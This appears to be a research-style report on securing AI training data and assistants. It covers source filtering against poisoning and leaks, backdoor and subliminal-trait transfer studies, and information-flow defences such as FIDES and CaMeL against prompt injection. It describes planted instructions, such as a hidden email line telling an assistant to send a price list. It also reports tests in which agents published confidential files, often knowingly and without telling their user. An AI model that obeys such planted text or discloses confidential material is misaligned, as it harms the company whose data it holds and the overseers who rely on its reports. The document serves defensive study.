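This would add little time, since a snapshot of the English edition already takes nearly a day. The estimate assumes the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

A more thorough option is to copy the article, wait a day and then apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors revert about half of the bad edits they eventually catch within five minutes, and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the number of these edits that reach the snapshot by a factor of five. Only trusted editors' corrections can count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. The training set would be a day older, which matters little.

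Both percentages leave out bad edits that nobody notices. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators. An article on seals for an uncommon pump is likely to be very quiet.

Graf and colleagues propose a version of this for the rest of the web, in which a developer compares copies of the same page from successive crawls and treats newly added comments as riskier. The method needs an earlier copy of the page, but many of the URLs in any crawl are new.

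### Scanning for secrets and personal data

Scanners find secrets mainly by their format. Many services issue keys with a fixed length and a recognisable beginning, and payment card numbers include a check digit that would be wrong in nine out of ten random numbers. The scanner can replace each match with a placeholder and keep the rest of the page.

Truffle Security counted only working keys because it wanted to warn their owners. A training filter should remove expired and untested ones too.

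False alarms do more damage if the developer deletes whole pages instead of replacing the flagged strings. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless pages in an archive the size of the one Truffle searched, it would produce nearly 27 million false alarms, about ten times the number of pages on which Truffle found working keys. Deleting that many pages could remove much of the web's programming advice, while replacing a harmless string on each would do little damage.

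Personal data is harder to recognise because names and addresses have no fixed format, and a program that finds a name can't easily tell whether it belongs to a private customer or the author of an article. The face-blurring software used on CommonPool missed many faces, even though it only had to find faces. The price list would probably pass any such scanner because it consists of company names and percentages, like thousands of catalogues that their owners want people to read. Searching for the word "confidential" would help only if the manufacturer had put that word on the list.

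### How many planted documents survive

Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the final training set, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. If a filter removes each planted document with probability r, independently of the others, the attacker has to plant about

250 / (1 − r).

The last column of the table applies this to comments on other people's pages, using the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for the usual text extraction and quality filters. It assumes the attacker tries only pages with comment sections and the source filter is used in addition to the usual filters.

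| Share removed by the source filter | Documents to plant | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 6,300 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 630,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 6.3 million |

These numbers are averages. An attacker who plants 2,500 documents against a filter that removes 90% of them has about an even chance of getting at least 250 through, and needs to plant about 2,760 for a 95% chance.

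Each further step in a filter's accuracy, such as from 90% to 99%, makes the attack ten times more work. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they have to catch almost every planted document.

The formula fails for the attacks that matter most, because a source filter usually makes one decision for a whole site. If the trade wiki is on the approved list and an attacker steals an administrator's password, all 250 altered pages get through. The filter may still remove 99% of planted text on average, but attackers can find out in advance which sites pass and target those, because developers of open training sets publish their sources and filtering tools. For text planted on an approved site, r is zero, so the attack's success depends on how well that site protects its passwords.

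A developer can limit the damage by capping the number of documents from each site. With a cap of 50, the attacker would have to compromise at least five approved sites. But this cap would also exclude nearly all of Wikipedia, so the developer would need exceptions for large sites, which are the ones an attacker would most like to control.

Unlike a poisoning attack, a leak doesn't require a minimum number of documents. A filter that removes 99% of accidentally published price lists still lets 1% into the training set, though a model is unlikely to memorize a list that appears only once.

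### What content filters catch

Content filters screen the text itself, and they can work very well when the developer knows what to look for. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version of their filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining set. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

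The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text. The models had little knowledge of the dangerous biology but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models could withstand when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use the information when the researchers put it in the context.

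O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. A price list is this kind of precise knowledge. The developer of a general model can't list every company's secrets, but the pump manufacturer knows its own. It could remove every quotation and discount table from the training data before fine-tuning an assistant, and keep those documents in an index that checks permissions. The assistant could still quote a price to a salesperson who is entitled to see it.

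Filters have a worse record against poison, because the attacker chooses the wording. One type of filter drops the examples that a model predicts least well. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that, in a test with 10,000 examples, removing half of the training data this way eliminated 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would have. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 examples designed to extract private data with 5,040 ordinary ones, and most of the filters they tried caught none of the 100. In the comment experiment, ordinary filters let through 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with real ones, so the outcome depended mostly on the rest of the page.

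Poisoned text is easier to catch when no one has tried to disguise it. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack in which the researchers made no such attempt, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality.

Some content filters also depend on provenance, because they compare each example with a small set that someone has verified as clean. According to *SAGE* (2026), one such detector for images did worse than random guessing when a single poisoned image got into a verified set of 100.

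### Traits that pass through filtered data

Content filtering can fail on text written by another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A "teacher" model told to love cats continued lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers threw away any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. A filter that looks for mentions of cats can't prevent this, because the training data contains none.

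Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in open models. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights, and with LoRA it was strong only at certain settings. It also depended on the student having the same standing instructions in the test as in training. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched and 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that fine-tunes a model often uses LoRA and keeps the same instructions.

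A later attack removed some of these limits. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) had a teacher model write short answers to ordinary questions, with hidden instructions to admire a chosen subject such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, but models from other developers still picked up the preference when trained on the rest. As a baseline, they trained GPT-4.1 on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed, and it named Reagan in 80% of its answers about its favourites. A filter given a full description of the attack reduced this only to 64%, and rewording every answer with another model reduced it to 60%. None of the main filters identified more than 6% of the poisoned examples.

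However, the attack needed a large share of the training data. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and in most of the experiments every example was poisoned. A contractor who sells a company a ready-made fine-tuning set could arrange that, but someone who leaves a few hundred comments on the web couldn't. A source filter is most useful against such a contractor, because the buyer can ask a single supplier which model wrote the answers and under what instructions. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the finished model, though they tested only the audits. Asking the model direct questions exposed the simple version of the attack but was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

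### The cost of using only known sources

The best evidence on how much performance a developer loses by choosing sources strictly comes from research on copyright. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and computer code. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this text, and both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets.

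The restriction therefore did little harm to a model that was small by 2023 standards, but it would hurt a leading developer much more. At roughly four bytes per token, 8 terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the minimum token count OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra.

It also took a lot of manual work. Software searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with a Creative Commons notice, but such a notice may cover only one photograph on the page. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. The team also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels individually, and rejected some large collections because of "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a work republishes it under a false licence. A false statement about who wrote a page or when would spread the same way, since everyone who copies the page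 would copy the statement too.

Choosing openly licensed training data does not protect against poisoning. The Common Pile includes wikis, question-and-answer forums, GitHub discussions and public chat logs, all of which strangers can write to. If a trade wiki has an open licence, so does any text a seller adds to it. To guard against poisoning, a developer would have to choose sources by who can edit them, which would exclude a different and perhaps larger part of the web than filtering by licence does.

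### The lack of direct tests

There are few direct tests of source filtering as a defence. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same model with and without a source filter and compared how often poisoning succeeded or private text leaked. Hu and colleagues argue that the origin of pretraining data should be part of an agent's security, and Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but neither team tested its proposal. A fair test would also need a third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, because removing half the text at random would also remove about half the poison.

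Until someone runs that test, the case for source filtering rests on reasoning about how it works, and there are several objections to it. One is that a correctly identified source can still be wrong. The seal seller's claims about its seals are advertising, even when they come from its own website. Provenance helps a little, since a developer can give less weight to what sellers say about their own products, but the developer still has to judge each source, which a hash can't do.

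A well-known site can also contain text from people its operators don't know. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main article during text extraction, then filtering them more strictly or dropping them. This looks practical, because 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample ran on a single platform, WordPress. It wouldn't help with a wiki, because outside contributors write the articles themselves.

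The price list is the hardest case, because even an accurate record can't show that somebody in sales published it by mistake. Nothing suggests a mistake until the page disappears, and the recheck will miss that if the developer trains on the crawl before anyone notices the error.

Synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites, has no record of its origin unless the developer keeps one. A rewritten page has a new hash and no web address, but it can still contain a false claim from the original. The developer would need to store the original's address and the name of the rewriting model with every rewritten passage. This is difficult when a passage combines ten pages, and impossible when a model generates text without a source page. Kandpal and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding text generated by language models, though they did so because they were unsure of its copyright status.

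### Official guidance and disclosure rules

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from allied countries published *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance covers three main risks, which are weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, the growing mismatch between old training data and a changing world. The agencies urge organisations to track data provenance and digitally sign changes to datasets, according to a summary by the software vendor Island. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so it shows who approved a change and whether the file is intact. In its announcement (2025), CISA encourages federal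 agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

NIST, the US standards agency, also gives voluntary advice in AI 100-2, its report on attacks against machine learning, which it revised in March 2025. For web data, it recommends that publishers supply hashes and downloaders check them. It considers filtering useful but warns that poisoned data can be very hard to find in a large training set.

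European and Californian laws require developers to disclose information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets, the names of the developer's crawlers and the period in which they collected data. It also includes the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of text, with a shorter list for small companies. No developer had listed specific websites in the summaries that the AI Accountability Lab reviewed.

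California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to provide a high-level summary of the datasets used to train generative AI systems that they offer to Californians. They must name the sources or owners of the datasets and state when they collected the data and whether it includes personal information, copyrighted work or synthetic text.

Neither law requires a developer to filter by source, and even if a developer fully complied with both, the pump manufacturer still wouldn't know whether a model had trained on its price list. A small manufacturer's website is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains. If the developer published a complete list of addresses, the manufacturer could check, but attackers could also see which sites to target. A developer could avoid this by keeping the detailed record private and answering site owners' questions about their own pages.

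## Tracking sources and permissions while the assistant answers

Even if a developer trained the model only on text from known, honest sources, the pump manufacturer's assistant could still leak the price list, because it reads new text with every request, such as an email that arrived this morning. While the assistant is answering, the company can still tell where each passage came from. Software outside the model can keep a record of these sources from retrieval to answer and use it to control what the model may read and where its output may go.

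### Permissions at the moment of the question

A search index can store each passage with a list of the people who may open its source file. When an employee asks a question, the software gives the model only passages from files that employee may open. This is much safer than giving the model everything and telling it to keep some files secret, because no wording can make a model reveal a file it never received.

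The assistant's record of who may open each file has to be current. If a salesperson moves to the warehouse on Monday and loses access to the price list, but the index last copied the permissions on Friday, the assistant will keep answering that person's questions from the price list until the next update. The software can avoid this by checking permissions with the file system just before it uses a passage, which adds a short delay. In a group chat, it should use only files that everyone in the chat may open, since they will all see the answer.

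Deleting a file doesn't necessarily remove its contents from an assistant's software, which may hold copies in the index, a cache, summaries and saved memories. For example, Copilot supplied code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub, even after Bing had closed its public cache. If every copy carries the name of the file it came from, the software can find and delete them all, except for answers that employees have already forwarded.

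Permissions usually apply to whole files, but one price quote can contain both a harmless product description and a secret discount. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses a second model to remove the secret parts of retrieved text before the answering model sees it. The company writes rules in ordinary language, such as "hide customers' discounts", and the software attaches each rule to the passages closest to it in meaning. When a question retrieves one of these passages, the second model either replaces the secret with a placeholder or rewords the text. This model never sees the user's question, so users can't persuade it to reveal a secret. The paper reports a privacy score up to 58% better than that of existing approaches.

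SD-RAG assumes that only trusted people can write to the document collection. A planted document could contain instructions aimed at the second model, an attack the system isn't designed to stop. The system also doesn't enforce rules implied by the ones the company wrote. If it hides the discount but leaves a list price of 1,000 euros and an invoice for 850, any reader can work out the 15%. SD-RAG therefore seems better suited to a public chatbot that answers from a company's own documents than to an assistant that reads outside email.

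### Two labels on every passage

In the Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use labels to determine whether the price list may leave the company and who asked for it to be sent, which a permission check doesn't settle. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of text, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source.

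Suppose the smaller customer emails a salesperson to ask for a better price, copies in the sales manager, and hides a line telling any AI assistant to send back the full price list. The salesperson sees only the request for a better price and asks the assistant to summarise the email, add the discounts that similar customers get, and send the result to the sales manager.

| Text | Who may read it | Trusted |
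|---|---|---|
| Salesperson's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Customer's email | Customer, salesperson, sales manager | No |
| Price list | Salesperson, sales manager, finance director | Yes |
| Summary of both | Salesperson, sales manager | No |

If two sources have permitted readers S₁ and S₂, anything made from both has the permitted readers

S = S₁ ∩ S₂,

which are the people on both lists. The summary counts as trusted only if both sources are. The software applies the labels to the whole summary because nobody can reliably trace which parts of its input a language model used for which words.

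This is cautious. The finance director can read the price list but wasn't copied in on the email, so they aren't allowed to read the summary, even though nobody would mind if they did. As an assistant combines more files, the list of permitted readers can only shrink, and by the end of a long task the salesperson may be the only person left on it.

### Rules the model can't override

Before the assistant uses a tool, such as one that sends email, ordinary software checks the labels against the company's rules. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules, one of which covers confidentiality. It lets text with permitted readers S go to recipients R only if every recipient is a permitted reader (R ⊆ S). The summary can therefore go to the sales manager, but the price list can't go to the customer, however persuasive the hidden line is.

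The trust rule allows an important action only if untrusted text played no part in choosing it. In an ordinary assistant, once the model has read the customer's email, the software has to treat every later decision as possibly influenced by that email, so it would also block the harmless summary to the manager.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding the email from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns text with a stricter label than anything the planner has seen so far, the software stores the text and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise "email 1" and the price list. The planner then sends the summary to the manager without reading it. Because the planner chose the action and the recipient from the salesperson's request alone, a rule can allow the message even though its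 contents are untrusted.

The hidden line reaches only the second model, where it can spoil the summary but can't send anything. But if the email includes a claim that the company has already promised this customer 30%, the summary may repeat it, and the labels show the manager only that the claim came from an untrusted source.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the text, for example when an employee asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. FIDES can use software to restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. A malicious email could still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

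If the labels and rules are right, FIDES guarantees that confidential text can't flow directly to anyone who isn't on the text's list of permitted readers. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the assistant's choices. For example, if the assistant offers a call only to customers whose discount is below 10%, the offer reveals something about the customer's discount.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o and no rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either. So the rules provided the security, and hiding the text mainly let the assistant do more work while the rules were on.

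The zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them. Across all the planners, most of the discounted cases were ones where the rules had blocked the action, the rules had allowed it because it exposed nothing confidential, or the attack had only altered some text. A company with looser rules would have to allow more of what an attacker asks for.

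### CaMeL and its plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, sets the whole plan before the assistant reads any outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out. The other, which has no tools, handles untrusted text when the program calls for it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software that runs the program tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses those tags to allow or deny each tool call.

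The program may contain alternatives, such as replying if an email asks a question and filing it otherwise. Outside text can influence which alternative runs, but it can't add a new one. If the program has no line that emails the price list to the customer, the customer's email can't add one. The policies are still necessary because outside text can change what goes into a step already in the program, such as an address that the second model copies out of an email.

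This guarantee applies to one assistant at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants and one sent messages. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the first two. But the coordinator included its summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers had set no confidentiality policies in this test.

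They then built a version that passes instructions and outside data to the next agent separately, so the labels aren't lost. On a benchmark of linked systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new version. The weakness rarely mattered in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows how a company has linked its assistants can target it.

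### Closing the ways out

A rule about sending email doesn't stop data from leaving by another route. EchoLeak and ReLeak got data out of Copilot through images, generated files and a program that was supposed to have no network access. The company therefore has to treat every server request as a message with recipients.

The bluntest control is an allow-list, a fixed list of addresses the assistant may contact. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested one on a simulated agent that held a fake secret and read hostile web pages. No attack got the secret out, and none could have, because the software checked only the destination and didn't need to recognise the secret. Separating the model that plans from the model that reads also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 90% of its useful tasks.

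An allow-list can fail because a trusted site passes requests on to outsiders, as some Microsoft services trusted by Copilot's browser policy did. It can also fail because a single site has both private and public pages, as GitHub does. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Coding agents need GitHub, so any workable allow-list would have included it. The software therefore has to check who can read the particular page (the set R in the confidentiality rule).

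### Relying on someone to notice the attack

Many companies rely instead on the model, or a separate detector, to recognise hostile instructions. These defences are easier to add because they need no labels and leave most ordinary work unaffected. The layered system by Ahmed and colleagues, for example, wraps around an existing model. Such defences can also do well on attacks that nobody has tailored to evade them. In Rahman and Kim's test, a dedicated detector flagged every attack that fooled the agent, with no false alarms, but SecAlign, a way of fine-tuning models to ignore injected instructions, let 32.5% of the attacks through.

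In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences against an attacker who learned from each refusal. Every defence that relied on a model to protect itself eventually failed. The attacker typed requests directly into a chatbot to get secrets from its standing instructions, so the experiment didn't involve planted documents. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing.

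The only defence that leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts was a simple program that compared each reply with the secret text and blocked any match. However, the experiment counted a leak only when the reply contained exact text from the instructions, which is also what the filter looked for, so a translated or encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted. Rahman and Kim did count encoded secrets, and their filter for outgoing text failed every time against an encoding it hadn't been built to recognise.

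A detector is still worth running before the stricter controls because it can stop crude attacks early and warn the company of attempted attacks, but the company shouldn't rely on it to protect the price list.

### Disclosure when nobody attacks

An assistant can disclose confidential text without being attacked, which leaves detectors nothing to detect. Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, asked agents built on five AI models to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal files, including board papers and customer data marked confidential. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), they made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models did so in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two models did so in 30 of 40. In 16 runs, an open-weight model published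 entire confidential files.

The agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway. Asking a person for approval didn't help much. In 69 of the 87 runs, the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the simulated user, and in 54 it published before the user replied. The experimenters had also told the simulated user to leave decisions to the agent's judgement, which a careful manager wouldn't do.

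The 87% comes from one task in one simulated company, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents leak in ordinary use, and Cyberhaven benefits from an alarming result. Software did most of the scoring, but people checked 29 of the runs and found a disclosure in all of them. Other evidence also suggests the problem is common. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated office work such as reporting to a boss or writing to an outside partner. LeadDev reports that the agents shared information they should have held back in 16% to 51% of cases, depending on the model.

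Labels could have prevented most of the disclosures in Cyberhaven's test. A report that draws on board papers inherits their short list of permitted readers, and anyone can read a public web page, so the confidentiality rule would have blocked publication. The block wouldn't have depended on the agent's judgement, and it would have applied even if the report copied only a single figure from a board paper. This is an inference from how the rule works, since Cyberhaven tested neither labels nor its own product.

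The trust rule would have made no difference, because the request came from a legitimate user and no hostile text was involved. Costa and colleagues point out that a system with only this rule treats any release it allows as intentional. A company that thinks only about attackers might choose that system. An allow-list wouldn't have helped either, because the task was to publish on the company's site.

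The confidentiality rule depends on accurate labels. Cyberhaven's files were already marked, but the pump manufacturer may never have marked its price list. If someone in sales saves the list in a folder that the software labels as public, the rule will let the agent publish it. The rule would also block an entire report because it contains one figure from a board paper. To publish the report, the agent would have to start again from unrestricted files, or someone with the authority would have to release the figure.

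### The cost in useful work

Strict rules also stop an assistant from doing things its users want. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues' planners completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking. The last column gives the share that an assistant could complete without the planner reading untrusted text.

| Setting | Ordinary planner, no rules | Ordinary planner, rules on | FIDES, rules on | Possible without reading untrusted text |
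|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 57.1% |

Protection cut the average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more than an ordinary planner under the same rules. This is true, but it doesn't show how much completion fell compared with having no rules.

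In the office and travel settings, most of the loss came from the model's mistakes. The rules would have allowed at least 90% of the tasks, but GPT-4o mixed up the names of stored texts or made needless tool calls. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found in October 2026 that the loss from their version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

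A better model can't do much about the banking tasks, because many of them ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, which the trust rule forbids. The labels matter more for these tasks. The researchers treated a whole type of text, such as the body of every email, as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The pump manufacturer could be more precise and trust its quotation procedure if only the sales manager can edit the file. The assistant could then follow the procedure, though anyone who stole the manager's password could rewrite it.

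The evidence conflicts on how much CaMeL reduces an assistant's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. This version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an assistant without it. The adaptation may have broken some tasks, so 29 is probably a low estimate, but buyers would be wise to test CaMeL on their own tasks.

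Protection also uses more tokens, which raises the cost of each request. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected assistant on the median AgentDojo task. Costa and colleagues didn't measure this for FIDES, but they note that each question to the second model adds tokens and delay. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a "token count explosion" when FIDES controlled a computer.

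For a company with confidential files, the realistic alternative to labels is often an assistant that asks a person to approve every email, rather than an unprotected one. People who approve 50 messages a day soon stop reading them. With labels, the software can send permitted messages without asking and request approval only for those that a rule has blocked. It can also write the request itself, listing the text, the recipients and the files the text came from, so that the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. A salesperson who gets two such requests a week has a fair chance of noticing that one of the emails would send the price list to a customer.
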